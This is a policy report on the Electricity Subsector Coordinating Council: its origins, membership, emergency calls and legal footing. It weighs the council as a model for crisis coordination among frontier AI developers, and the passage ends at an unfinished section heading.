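# The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council as a model for crisis coordination by frontier AI developers

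## What is the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, and why was it created?

The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (ESCC) is a voluntary body of US and Canadian utility chief executives that works with the US federal government on national-level threats to the power grid, from hurricanes to cyberattacks. Under its *Electricity Sub-Sector Coordinating Council Charter* (2023), the council governs itself, does no advocacy and answers to no federal regulator. The charter gives it no power to issue orders to utilities. The council is useful because it gives utility executives a standing channel of communication with the senior officials who run the federal disaster response.

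That line is relevant to anyone planning for emergencies at frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In both industries, broadly, private companies own and understand the systems, while the government is responsible for national security but could not run those systems itself. A serious AI incident, such as the theft of a model or a large attack carried out with one, could hit several companies at once and leave officials unsure whom to call. Utilities faced a similar problem and created the ESCC to deal with it, and a presidential advisory panel later cited the council as an example for other industries. However, the electricity industry is unusual, and some of what makes the ESCC work existed long before the council did.

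### Who owns the grid

According to the Department of Energy, private companies own more than 80 percent of US energy infrastructure, including oil and gas. There are three types of electric utility. Investor-owned utilities belong to shareholders, and state or federal regulators control their rates. Public power utilities belong to cities and other local public bodies, while cooperatives belong to their customers, many of them rural. Locally elected boards generally set the rates for public power utilities and cooperatives, with little outside oversight.

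The classes differ greatly in size. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council, a panel of senior figures from industry, local government and academia that advises the president, counted more than 3,200 electricity providers in *Executive Collaboration for the Nation's Strategic Critical Infrastructure* (2015). Investor-owned companies served about three quarters of customers. More than 2,000 providers were community-owned utilities, and about 900 were cooperatives and rural public power districts, which together made about 12 percent of electricity sales. Each class has its own trade association in Washington: the Edison Electric Institute for the investor-owned companies, the American Public Power Association, and the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association. These associations appoint most of the ESCC's members.

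Electric utilities can cooperate more easily than companies in other industries for two reasons. Most are regulated monopolies in their own territory, so a utility in Ohio loses no customers by helping one in Florida. Their systems are also connected, so trouble on one can spread to the next. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council attributed the industry's habit of working together to this shared dependence on the grid.

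Mutual assistance is the best-known product of that habit. When a storm brings down more lines than a utility can repair, other utilities lend it crews and equipment, and it reimburses them. Such agreements go back decades, and the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (ESCC) did not invent them. Its June 2017 fact sheet described separate voluntary programs in all three ownership classes.

The utilities also set up a body to write voluntary reliability standards, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). In 2006 it became a regulator, overseen by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. NERC runs the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), which NERC's *Statement on White House Cyber Security Strategy* calls "a clearinghouse for industry and its partners". The E-ISAC collects intelligence on cyber and physical threats and passes it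 to utilities with advice on reducing their exposure. The ESCC is for matters that need a chief executive and a senior government official, so warnings about a particular piece of malware go through the E-ISAC instead.

### How an industry pairs with the government

The US government designates 16 sectors as critical infrastructure because their failure would seriously harm the country's security, economy or public health. They include water, communications, financial services and energy. Electricity is one of the energy sector's two subsectors, and oil and natural gas is the other.

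Each sector is assigned a federal agency, called its Sector Risk Management Agency ("Sector-Specific Agency" in older documents). The energy sector's is the Department of Energy. Public agencies with a stake in a sector form a government coordinating council, and companies organize a sector coordinating council to represent them to the government. The ESCC is one of these industry councils, and its government counterpart is the Energy Government Coordinating Council, which the Department of Energy leads. The industry writes the ESCC's charter and submits it to the department, which affirms that the council is representative of the sector.

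This scheme does not require sector councils to include chief executives. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council's *Executive Collaboration for the Nation's Strategic Infrastructure* (December 2015) found that only a few councils had them as members. The electricity industry had an earlier sector council before the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council was created.

### From a NERC committee to a chief executives' council

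The older body had the same name. The Department of Energy's *Energy Sector-Specific Plan* (2010) drew on the work of two energy sector coordinating councils that already existed. NERC's *Board of Trustees Meeting Agenda* (2010), for a meeting that November, lists an "Electricity Sub-Sector Coordinating Council" among the standing committees due to report to the trustees. The council's main product that year was a strategic roadmap, meant to advise NERC's board on rare but severe risks to the grid. NERC's chief executive, Gerry Cauley, presented a draft on August 5, 2010.

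At the same August meeting, Cauley also proposed an "Executive Forum on Reliability", where senior people from the federal regulator, its Canadian counterparts, NERC and the industry could share their views without making decisions. According to the minutes in NERC's November papers, the trustees and industry members discussed the idea at length and agreed that they did not need a new forum at that time. Cauley said he would arrange periodic summits instead, and that more consistent involvement by chief executives was critical.

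Eleven weeks later, on October 19, 2010, the National Infrastructure Advisory Council also proposed an executive forum, but with the White House as the counterpart. The first recommendation in its report, *A Framework for Establishing Critical Infrastructure Resilience Goals* (2010), was that the White House open "an executive-level dialogue with electricity and nuclear sector CEOs" about the roles of government and industry when the country faces rare, high-impact risks to its infrastructure.

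The panel had reached this view through an exercise in which a study group of utility executives and security specialists ran an all-day simulation of an extreme disaster on Baltimore Gas and Electric's system. A roundtable of chief executives and other senior managers then reviewed the results. The gaps they found included the lack of an industry plan for a major national disaster, although utilities had robust emergency plans of their own. Power companies felt they were not getting timely, usable threat information from the government, partly because few of their staff had the clearances to receive it. Many utilities could not tell which federal agency would be in charge in a cyber emergency. Extra-high-voltage transformers took 18 to 24 months to manufacture, and utilities kept few spares.

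Industry and government could already discuss such things in closed meetings under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), the legal framework for such meetings at the time. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council called CIPAC an excellent model but objected to the rank of the people who attended. They brought technical expertise, but most of them "are not empowered to make decisions for other parts of their organization" or able to sway the chief executives of their sector. For example, a security manager can agree that the industry needs more spare transformers, but someone else decides whether to buy them.

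The panel had been asking for chief executives to take part in one form or another since 2006. The idea came partly from inside the industry, as Michael Wallace, who co-chaired the 2010 study, was vice chairman and chief operating officer of Constellation Energy, then the parent company of Baltimore Gas and Electric.

Nothing visible came of it for twenty-one months. The fullest account of what followed is the industry's own, a May 2016 leaflet by the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (2016). In July 2012 an ad hoc group of utility chief executives met Energy Secretary Steven Chu and Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano. Those meetings led to a classified briefing for the industry in September. In January 2013 the chief executives convened as the Joint Electric Executive Committee, with a commitment to meet the deputy secretaries of the two departments every quarter. That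 committee then became the ESCC.

Superstorm Sandy struck the East Coast in late October 2012, after the briefing and before the committee. The secretaries and the chief executives were already talking by then, so the storm did not start the dialogue. It may well have hastened the step from ad hoc meetings to a quarterly commitment, which came within three months. The council's accounts of its origin, from 2016 and a year later (Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, 2017), do not mention Sandy and credit only the 2010 recommendation. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council also named its own earlier report as the catalyst, though it added that contact between chief executives and the government during Sandy had sped up the deployment of resources.

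The council's steering committee approved its founding document, the *Electricity Sub-Sector Coordinating Council Charter* (2013), on August 5, 2013, three years to the day after NERC's trustees had turned down the executive forum. This is the best date for the start of the CEO-led council. The charter set a membership of "CEO level representatives" and expressly based the council's mission on the 2010 recommendation. The chief executives took over the name and the role of sector coordinating council, which federal policy already provided for. NERC, which had previously received the council's advice, now held one of its thirty seats. The council's first objectives were to coordinate with the government and other sectors, get more people access to classified threat information, spread useful security technology, and plan jointly for national emergencies.

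The advisory panel had recommended a dialogue on the roles of "the private and public sectors". The 2013 charter changed this to the roles of "the industry", and the version that the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council printed as a quotation in 2016 mentions only "the private sector". The change may have been accidental, but a reader of the council's literature would not know that the panel had also asked the government to define its own role.

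The council now operates under its May 2023 charter, with 27 members and no reserved seat for NERC or the advisory panel. The charter added the objective of "unity of effort and unity of message" across the industry before, during and after a national event. The council's agenda has also widened. The American Public Power Association now lists three main priorities for its work with the government: the security and national defense of the grid, emergency preparedness, and "energy dominance and resource adequacy". The third goes beyond disaster response, combining a Trump administration slogan with the long-term question of whether there will be enough power.

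### The advisory panel's praise

The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (ESCC) owes its reputation outside the electricity industry largely to one endorsement, from the National Infrastructure Advisory Council. According to the ESCC's June 2017 fact sheet, the advisory council called it "a model" for how critical infrastructure sectors can work with government more effectively.

In March 2015 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council called the electricity subsector "the best example currently in CEO engagement with the Federal government". It recommended a new Strategic Infrastructure Executive Council, in which chief executives from electricity, water, transportation, communications and financial services would meet their federal counterparts, with the electricity subsector as sponsor. In a follow-up that December, the advisory council explained that the new body would formalize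 direct engagement along the lines of "the CEO model in the Electricity sector". The advisory council also called the subsector a "best practice".

The panel's praise may deserve limited weight, partly because the panel was judging something it had proposed. Wallace co-chaired the 2010 study and chaired the 2015 working group. The 2013 charter gave the panel a seat on the ESCC's steering committee, and the 2016 and 2017 rosters list Wallace in that seat. The panel drew its evidence from 19 interviews across six sectors, written submissions and public sources, and it acknowledged that its data were limited. It praised engagement, by which it meant bringing parties together to solve a problem they had jointly identified. This praise does not show that power was restored sooner. Even on engagement, the case study is mixed. Early on, the parties agreed on actions faster than they carried them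 out, and the effort began to stall.

The National Infrastructure Advisory Council also wrote that no single governance model would suit every sector, and that experience with one "will often not be applicable to another". An administration official told its interviewers that the electricity approach did not work even for oil and gas, the other half of the energy sector, where most companies are international and antitrust law is a bigger obstacle. The five-sector council was also slow to start. Federal agencies and sector councils raised enough questions that the National Security Council sent the recommendations back for clarification in August 2015. By June 2017 the ESCC was describing plans for a smaller group covering electricity, communications and finance.

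The panel's interviews in the communications industry may be the most relevant to AI. Companies there compete hard for the same customers, and they worried about antitrust law, liability and losing ground to rivals. Some thought that sharing even their plans for operating through a disaster could hurt their market position. Frontier AI developers also compete for the same customers, and do so worldwide, so they look much more like those companies than like neighboring electric monopolies.

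## Who sits on the council, and what does it do in an emergency?

The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council has 27 seats, and the heads of three trade associations control 24 of them. Under its May 2023 charter, a six-person executive committee leads the council. The committee consists of the chief executives of the American Public Power Association, the Edison Electric Institute and the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association, plus three utility chief executives who serve as co-chairs, one from each ownership class. Each association's head appoints the co-chair for its ownership class, and the association reviews the appointment every two years. The other 21 seats go to executives who represent the members of five associations.

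| Group | Executive committee | Other seats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor-owned companies | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Public power utilities | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Cooperatives | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Canadian utilities | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Clean power companies | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 6 | 21 | 27 |

The three association heads hold three seats and appoint the co-chairs and 18 of the other members. Electricity Canada, Canada's industry association, appoints two members, and the American Clean Power Association appoints one. Investor-owned companies have just over half of the seats, although they serve about three quarters of US customers. The three ownership classes are equal on the executive committee, so cooperatives have as much say there as investor-owned companies.

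The May 2023 charter appears to be the current one, because the roster in the ESCC's April 2026 brochure matches the charter's seats in every group. The roster includes the chief executives of Duke Energy, Southern Company and Exelon, as well as the head of the Wakefield Municipal Gas & Light Department, which serves a town in Massachusetts. Members have no term limits, and some stay for a long time. Duane Highley was the cooperatives' co-chair in May 2016 (ESCC, 2016) and held the same position in April 2026, after moving to a different cooperative.

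The 2023 charter also narrowed the council's leadership. The council's January 2023 roster still listed a ten-member steering committee, with seats for NERC, the nuclear industry, independent power producers, a research institute and the regional grid operators (ESCC, 2023). Such bodies can now take part in their own right only as non-voting advisers. The loss of the grid operators may matter most, because they direct the flow of power across whole regions from minute to minute. Ontario's grid operator still has a seat, but it is one of those allotted to Canada.

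The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council's current charter gives little guidance on how members make decisions. It calls the advisers non-voting but sets no voting rule for the members. It encourages members who disagree to express their "divergent concerns and perspectives" but doesn't provide a way to settle the disagreement. The 2013 charter was more specific. It required the council to make its decisions at a properly called meeting and allowed amendments only by a two-thirds vote of the steering committee.

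### Staff, working groups and ordinary meetings

The council has no staff of its own. The three US utility associations lend it a secretariat, which had seven people in April 2026. The secretariat keeps the council in touch with the government and the E-ISAC, and passes the council's news on to utilities. This saves the council money, but the associations also lobby the government, while the charter describes the council as "non-advocacy". The council's activities under the charter include giving the government input on the "risks, benefits, and potential implications" of its policies for the industry, which can be hard to tell apart from advocacy.

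Most of the council's work between meetings happens in subgroups, and the charter limits what they may take up. The executive committee can form one only if more suitable organizations, such as the trade associations, are not already dealing with the issue or cannot do so. The issue must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It is a disaster or threat that could affect the grid at a national level.
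- It requires senior federal officials.
- It requires chief executives.
- It is national in scope. Regional issues count only if they affect national security or could lead to a national response.

Each subgroup works from a written statement with goals, deliverables and an end date. These requirements should keep routine business away from the chief executives, though the executive committee itself judges whether an issue needs their attention.

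The best-documented subgroup dealt with COVID-19. According to the ESCC, more than 300 volunteers from utilities, related industries and the federal government joined it in early 2020. Within days they produced a guide to keeping the grid running through the pandemic, and the guide eventually went through ten versions. Other subgroups have worked on transformer shortages and wildfires. Wildfire is a regional problem for much of the industry, but the council treats it as a national one, partly because utilities need permission from federal land agencies to clear and maintain the land around their lines.

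The council has also relied on executives one level below chief executive. In 2016, a working group of chief operating officers, chief information officers and others in similar roles met by phone every month. It set up small teams to carry out the goals that the chief executives had agreed on with the government's deputy secretaries. The 2023 charter does not mention this group.

The full council must meet at least once a year. Members should get ten business days' notice if possible, but the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council's 2023 charter lets the co-chairs convene them on shorter notice when a national emergency threatens or has begun. The 2013 charter had no such clause.

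An ordinary meeting looks more like a long briefing than a crisis call. One agenda, the ESCC and EGCC's *Joint Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (ESCC) & Energy Government Coordinating Council (EGCC)* (2025), became public through a lawsuit, *Sierra Club v. Department of Energy*. It covers a meeting of the council and its government counterpart at the Department of Energy on June 27, 2025. The meeting began at 9:30 with 90 minutes of briefing and discussion at the secret level. The next hour was classified above ordinary top secret, at a level that covers sensitive intelligence and requires special access. After lunch, industry and government met in an unclassified session from 12:15 to 3:00.

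That session opened with ten minutes of remarks, followed by 50 minutes on "Energy Dominance and Resource Adequacy", 45 minutes each on emergency preparedness and grid security, and 15 minutes on action items. The agenda shows that classified briefings took up nearly half of the day, but it does not record what anyone said or agreed to. The 2013 charter expressly did not require members to have a security clearance, and the 2023 charter does not mention clearances. A chief executive without one can therefore sit on the council but would presumably miss the morning's classified briefings.

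### How an emergency reaches the chief executives

The council has an emergency plan called the ESCC Playbook. According to the ESCC, it sets out the roles of council members and of the organizations that protect the grid and restore power, in normal times and in a crisis. In January 2023 the ESCC wrote that it updated the Playbook every year, tested it in exercises and used it in real events.

The council does not appear to have published the Playbook. The most useful public evidence of its contents comes from the American Public Power Association, which has to explain to its members how to call on the council. Investor-owned companies and cooperatives probably go through their own associations in a similar way, but the public documents give much less detail about them.

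If a city-owned utility finds malware in the computers that control its substations, the American Public Power Association's *Public Power Cyber Incident Response Playbook* advises it to alert the association and to report the incident early to the E-ISAC. The E-ISAC can check whether other utilities have seen the same thing. Either organization can then set up conference calls with the rest of the industry or ask the council to activate the separate ESCC Playbook. Some utilities must also report to the Department of Energy, within one hour if a cyber event interrupts operations and within six hours if it could affect the reliability or adequacy of the power supply. The department may therefore know about an attack before any chief executive joins a call.

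The guide includes a sample severity scale from 0 to 5, which follows the one federal cyber agencies use. Levels 1 to 3 are for trouble in business systems, such as billing. Levels 4 and 5 are for attacks on the systems that deliver power, with Level 5 reserved for attacks that directly affect delivery. In *Can Your Utility Survive a Cyber Attack?*, Jack Eisenhauer, a consultant who presented the guide to utilities, noted that the ESCC Playbook also uses the federal levels and that the association supports activating the Playbook when an incident affects more than one organization.

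However, no public document ties activation to a particular level. The American Public Power Association warns that even a minor incident may need an industry-wide response if it affects several utilities or attracts national media attention. Without a fixed threshold, the council can start early, before anyone knows how bad the damage is, but somebody has to decide to request activation. It is unclear whether the co-chairs must approve a request, or how quickly they would have to act on it.

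### Who joins the calls, and what they settle

A hurricane usually gives several days' warning, and the calls follow a more regular pattern. The American Public Power Association's *Attachment C Coordination Meetings & Agendas* (2024) lists the calls that its national coordinator attends in a large event. Two involve the council directly: an industry and government "Unity of Effort and Message Call" and a call for the council's leadership at chief executive level. The coordinator also joins a "Tri-Sector Call" with the finance and telecommunications industries, and calls run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), including one for communications staff.

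The last of these came from the council's plan to work more closely with the two industries it depends on most in a long outage. By January 2023 the electricity industry and those two had a joint playbook for major incidents.

Technical staff seem to confer before the executives do. In GridEx III, a simulated attack on the grid in November 2015, the E-ISAC and NERC staff held a call to share reports from utilities and describe the state of the grid. According to NERC's *Grid Security Exercise GridEx III Report* (2016), the council held its own call just afterwards. A real emergency might be less orderly, but this sequence makes sense because chief executives can do little until they know which facilities are down and whether the attacks are connected.

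The public record is less clear about who joins the calls. A June 2017 brochure from the ESCC (2017) names the groups involved in its work but not the participants in any particular call. The industry groups are utilities, trade associations, grid operators, NERC and the E-ISAC. The government groups include federal agencies, regulators, law enforcement, state and local officials, and Canadian authorities. The council's 2026 brochure adds the White House National Security Council and the intelligence agencies to its list of partners. The participants presumably depend on the emergency, since responding to a hurricane requires FEMA more than intelligence officers.

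According to the 2017 brochure, senior people arrange security for repair crews and places to gather crews and equipment. They also decide what to tell the media, who gets scarce equipment and experts, and which repairs come first. The ESCC expects them to support "deviation from standard procedures" when the normal rules would slow the response. Only the government can waive its rules or issue an emergency order, which is one reason to have senior officials on the call.

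The brochure also mentions conflicts between "investigation versus restoration". After a cyberattack, a utility wants its systems back as soon as possible, while investigators want to know who got in and how. The American Public Power Association's cyber guide shows how these aims conflict. Shutting down a server erases the evidence in its temporary memory, and police may ask for the original hard drives. Restoring from a backup too early can also let the intruder back in, so the utility has its own reasons to wait. An engineer and an FBI agent may be unable to resolve such a dispute on site, particularly if it involves many utilities, but their superiors can agree on a rule for all the utilities.

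### From the executives to the crews

In public power, the executives' decisions reach the people doing the work through a daily National Mutual Aid Call, which the American Public Power Association's national coordinator runs during large events. The standard agenda in the association's 2024 document begins with a situation report. The coordinator then summarizes the previous day's council calls with the Department of Energy and the rest of the industry. Next, coordinators from the affected areas report, and the group reviews the number of outages and any unmet requests for help. The calls continue until no unmet requests remain or local coordinators can manage by themselves.

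Information also travels upward, because the coordinator reports on the state of public power during the industry and government calls. Senior officials can therefore learn of a crew shortage in a small town within a day or so, even if the town's utility does not know whom to call in Washington. News from the executives can be a day old by the time it reaches the mutual aid call. That is probably fast enough for rebuilding power lines, which takes days or weeks, but it would be too slow for a fast-moving cyberattack, where the E-ISAC's alerts and direct contact between utilities matter more.

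All of this depends on working phones and internet connections, which a long blackout could disable. The council has worked on the problem with the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body. They tested several backup technologies in 2019, and the council still called emergency communications a top priority in April 2026.

### Unity of effort and unity of message

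The council's motto is "unity of effort and unity of message", meaning that companies and agencies work toward the same priorities and give the public consistent information. The council now traces this approach to Superstorm Sandy in 2012, after which it and the Department of Energy committed to a coordinated process for natural disasters.

A common message helps people plan during an outage. Participants in the executive session of GridEx III concluded that people need to know what is happening so that they can decide how to look after themselves. People cannot plan if a utility promises power by Friday and the governor promises it by Wednesday. The executives also expected a long outage to disrupt television, radio and newspapers, which would make it harder to correct a mistake.

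Communications staff handle much of the coordination of messages. Each utility speaks for itself, and the American Public Power Association advises utilities to have their lawyers approve every outside statement about a cyber incident. The association's public affairs team works with the council on what the industry should say, and can help utilities struggling with the press or social media. The council then issues its own statements. A January 2025 copy of the ESCC's website lists statements on hurricanes, the 2020 compromise of SolarWinds software and the 2022 attacks on North Carolina substations.

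A common message can also hide failures. In February 2018, five months after Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's grid, the council's website carried a release headed "Electric Power Industry Applauds Trump Administration", which praised the administration's "continued commitment" to the island. Anyone judging an emergency response needs other sources, because the council depends on good relations with federal officials and is poorly placed to tell the public when they are doing badly.

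### What the council cannot do

The council does not command crews or regulate anyone, and it cannot bind its own members. Line workers take orders from the utilities and contractors that employ them, and the mutual assistance networks match crews with places that need them. NERC and government regulators enforce the rules for the grid. The council's charter sets no penalty for a member who ignores what the others have agreed.

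When the chief executives decide something on a call, they are agreeing on what each of them will do next. These agreements can still be powerful because the people on the call can act on them immediately. The head of Duke Energy can send Duke's crews and equipment, and a deputy energy secretary can direct much of the department's response.

The executives' authority extends only to their own organizations. The great majority of the country's electricity providers have no seat on the council and hear from it through their associations, which can advise and persuade them but cannot give them orders. A utility can therefore refuse to give up a spare transformer. The council lists the "distribution of limited resources" among the conflicts its executives are meant to resolve, but no public document describes what happens if they cannot agree.

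## What does the council need from law and government?

The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (ESCC) is voluntary, but it depends on federal law. Its members need to advise officials in private and to share sensitive information without inviting lawsuits. They also need a government partner with the power and staff to act. The legal basis for private advice and information sharing became much less certain in 2025. The government's emergency powers over the grid remain strong, although utilities say that cooperating with it can expose them to lawsuits.

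### Advising officials in private

When a federal agency asks a group of outsiders for joint advice, the Federal Advisory Committee Act normally applies. It requires the agency to announce meetings in advance, open them to the public, balance the membership and keep public records. Utility executives are unlikely to describe the weak points of their substations in public.

Congress allowed the Department of Homeland Security to exempt some committees from these rules, and in 2006 the department used that power to create the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). The department's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2022) allowed industry's sector councils and their government counterparts to meet in private to plan, share threat information and work on emergency response. An official from the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security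 Agency (CISA) had to approve each meeting. In an urgent case, the agency responsible for a sector could set up an ad hoc group and choose its members.

The charter also dealt with security clearances, which the ESCC's own charters leave to its members. Federal agencies had to work with each sector council to make sure enough members could receive classified information. A council chair who lacked the highest clearance and did not want one had to name a cleared substitute with authority to make decisions. Councils also had to publish their charters and membership lists, which may be one reason why much more is public about the ESCC's structure than about its discussions.

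CIPAC's exemption covered only meetings meant to produce joint advice for the government, so utility executives could always meet among themselves without it. A hurricane call on which officials told utilities which roads were open may not have needed it either. The exemption also did not make documents secret. A former CISA official noted in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration* that people could still request records under the Freedom of Information Act.

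Kristi Noem, then the Secretary of Homeland Security, ended CIPAC in March 2025. The trade publication Smart Cities Dive reported that the administration gave little explanation beyond vague statements that CIPAC was not flexible enough for modern threats. Representatives of several industries said their sectors had stopped discussing some sensitive issues with the government. For example, *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute, reports that the oil and gas industry stopped giving the government its cyber working group's findings until the Department of Homeland Security restored legal protections.

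There is less evidence of an interruption in the electricity sector. The ESCC and its government counterpart still held their June 2025 meeting, three months after CIPAC ended. It is unclear what legal basis the Department of Energy used for it.

The utilities still wanted a replacement. At a House hearing on January 13, 2026, Scott Aaronson, a senior vice president of the Edison Electric Institute, spoke for the investor-owned companies. He urged the Department of Homeland Security to release its planned new framework soon because it "helps facilitate candid national security discussions" (Aaronson, 2026, *Statement of Scott I. Aaronson*). He gave no example of a discussion that had stopped. Utilities seem to have kept their contact with the government but become somewhat less sure what they could safely say.

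### What ANCHOR-CI restored

The replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), came on July 1, 2026. It restored the exemption from the advisory committee law, so industry councils can again give the government joint advice in private. It also allows new councils for particular regions, industries that span several sectors, and threats that affect more than one sector. The framework lasts two years, and the department can renew it for further two-year terms.

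The biggest change is who chooses the members. Under CIPAC, each industry picked its own representatives, and the responsible agency confirmed once a year that they were a fair cross-section. Under ANCHOR-CI, as FDD explained, that agency can recommend members, but the director of CISA makes the final decision. The director can also remove members.

This would be a significant change for the ESCC, because trade associations now choose most of its members and its main partner is the Department of Energy. If the new rules apply to it in full, an official in a different department could reject a utility chief executive chosen by the industry. FDD saw an advantage in central control, because CISA could gather the right people quickly without waiting for an industry to reach consensus. However, members whom an official can remove at will may be less willing to tell the government it is wrong.

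It is unclear whether the ESCC now operates under ANCHOR-CI. Its most recent brochure dates from April 2026, before the new framework existed. In HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, Kelly Rae Murray, a former CISA official who now runs a cross-sector coordination group, noted that the department's notice left out many details that CIPAC's charter had included, such as governance procedures, ethics requirements and how meetings are run. She expected these to appear in later bylaws.

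Industry's main complaint is about liability. Smart Cities Dive reported that ANCHOR-CI lacks CIPAC's liability protections. *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, from Health-ISAC, the health industry's equivalent of the E-ISAC, described those protections as the feature that industry valued most, because they let executives discuss incidents together without antitrust or regulatory exposure. FDD, however, wrote that the new framework preserves CIPAC's legal protections.

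The two sides may mean different things by "protections". The 2022 charter expressly exempted CIPAC from the advisory committee law, which is about openness and has little to do with lawsuits. A department normally cannot suspend antitrust law by writing a charter. Companies may have felt safe under CIPAC partly because a federal official had approved the meeting, which makes it harder to accuse the participants of secret collusion. If so, ANCHOR-CI could restore much of that sense of safety, but neither framework would replace a law that protects companies from lawsuits.

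### Protecting shared information

Congress did pass such a law for cyber threats. Suppose a utility finds malware in its control systems and sends a description to the E-ISAC and other utilities. A customer might use the warning as evidence in a lawsuit, and a regulator might treat it as an admission that the utility broke a rule. A confidentiality agreement, like the one in the council's Cyber Mutual Assistance program, binds the companies that sign it but not a regulator.

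The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes much of this risk. It allows but does not require companies to share defensive measures and signs of a cyber threat, such as the address of an attacker's server, with the government or one another. A company cannot be sued for sharing if it follows the Act's procedures, which include removing personal information unrelated to the threat. According to the law firm Hunton's summary, *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*, the Act also has safeguards on disclosure, legal privilege and regulators' use of the information.

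The American Public Power Association notes that the Act counts public power utilities as private entities, even though they are publicly owned. This helps a council that includes all three ownership classes, because the same rules cover a warning from Duke Energy and one from a small municipal utility.

Under the Act's antitrust provision, companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange threat information or help one another to prevent, investigate or contain a cyber threat. The protection for assistance also helps when one utility lends another its cyber experts. But the Act does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or exchanging plans for future competition. It also doesn't cover calls about a hurricane or a shortage of transformers, which are not cyber threats. These limits matter less to utilities with separate territories than they would to AI developers that compete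 for the same customers.

Aaronson told the House subcommittee that the Act's protections enabled much of the industry's partnership with the government. But those protections have lapsed twice. The Act first expired on September 30, 2025, at the end of its original ten-year term. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) recounts that Congress revived it on November 12, but only until January 30, 2026, and then let it expire again for several days.

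President Trump signed another renewal of CISA 2015 on February 3. It applied retroactively from the original expiration and ran until September 30, 2026, according to the legal analysis *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. A stopgap funding bill then extended it to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

The retroactive renewal protected companies that had shared information during the gaps, but they could not count on it at the time. A utility's lawyer deciding in October 2025 whether to approve a warning had to assume that Congress might never restore the protection, and a cautious one could have withheld the warning or at least delayed it.

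In early December 2026 the Act was again days from expiring. Renewal is held up mostly by a dispute over a separate issue, government pressure over online speech. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, wants any long renewal to include limits on such pressure. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), the committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, accused him of confusing the Act with the agency CISA, which has the same initials.

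The House version of the annual defense bill includes a ten-year renewal of the cyber threat information-sharing law, but the Senate version does not, Starks (2026) reported on November 2 in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. The day before, 35 business groups had asked Congress to put the renewal in the final bill, arguing that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders need to share information faster. Utilities were among the industries seeking an extension through 2035, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

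The lapses may have done less damage than these campaigns suggest. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share cyber intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or from sharing more. This is one person's impression, but it is plausible, because utilities have spent years building trust through the E-ISAC, while companies in a newer industry would still have to persuade their lawyers. Daniel also wanted Congress to add definitions for threats such as distillation attacks, which copy an AI model's abilities by training another model on its outputs.

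### When the government can give orders

The council can only ask a utility to keep a power plant running, but the Department of Energy can order it to. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act gives the department this power during a war or an emergency, such as a sudden jump in demand or a shortage of generating plants or fuel. The department can require companies to generate, deliver or transmit electricity without first holding a hearing. An order that conflicts with environmental law expires within 90 days unless the department renews it, and a company is not liable for breaking that law if obeying the order required it.

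The department uses this power often. On June 30, 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) issued an order for PJM, which operates the grid across a large part of the eastern United States. Demand was forecast to peak at about 160,000 megawatts on July 1 and 163,000 on July 2. Judging by its number, 202-26-33, the order was apparently the 33rd that year. In its background to the order, the department cited fast-growing demand, mainly from data centers. The department is therefore also using a power that Congress wrote for emergencies to help deal with a longer-term shortage of electricity.

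Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, lets the Secretary of Energy order whatever measures the secretary judges necessary to protect or restore critical parts of the grid in an emergency. The president must first declare a "grid security emergency" in writing. The cause can be a cyberattack, a physical attack, an electromagnetic pulse or a solar storm, and the danger must be present or imminent. Each order lasts up to 15 days, and the secretary can renew it.

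Section 215A also requires the secretary to consult the ESCC, among others, before issuing an order if there is time, though the secretary does not need the council's consent. Consultation lets utilities warn the secretary if an order would backfire, for example because disconnecting one facility would overload another.

An order also gives a utility some legal protection. Under section 215A, a utility that has to break a federal reliability standard to obey the order does not commit a violation. However, the section does not clearly prevent a factory from suing the utility for losses if the secretary's order diverted the factory's power.

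Aaronson raised this problem in his January 2026 testimony. He described the government ordering a utility to supply power to certain areas for national security reasons, or an agency asking one to leave a threat in its systems so that investigators could study it. He said existing law "does not provide sufficient legal liability protection" for utilities that cooperate in such cases.

Requests may be the harder problem for the ESCC because its calls rely on them. An informal request to leave an intruder in place is not an order under either section, so it gives the utility none of their protection. If the intruder then causes a blackout, the utility will have to explain why it did not act. A careful company might therefore insist on a written order, which could take up the time that a call between executives is supposed to save. Still, Aaronson was speaking for companies that would benefit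 from broader immunity. If Congress grants it, customers could have to bear their own losses unless the government agrees to pay.

### A weaker federal partner

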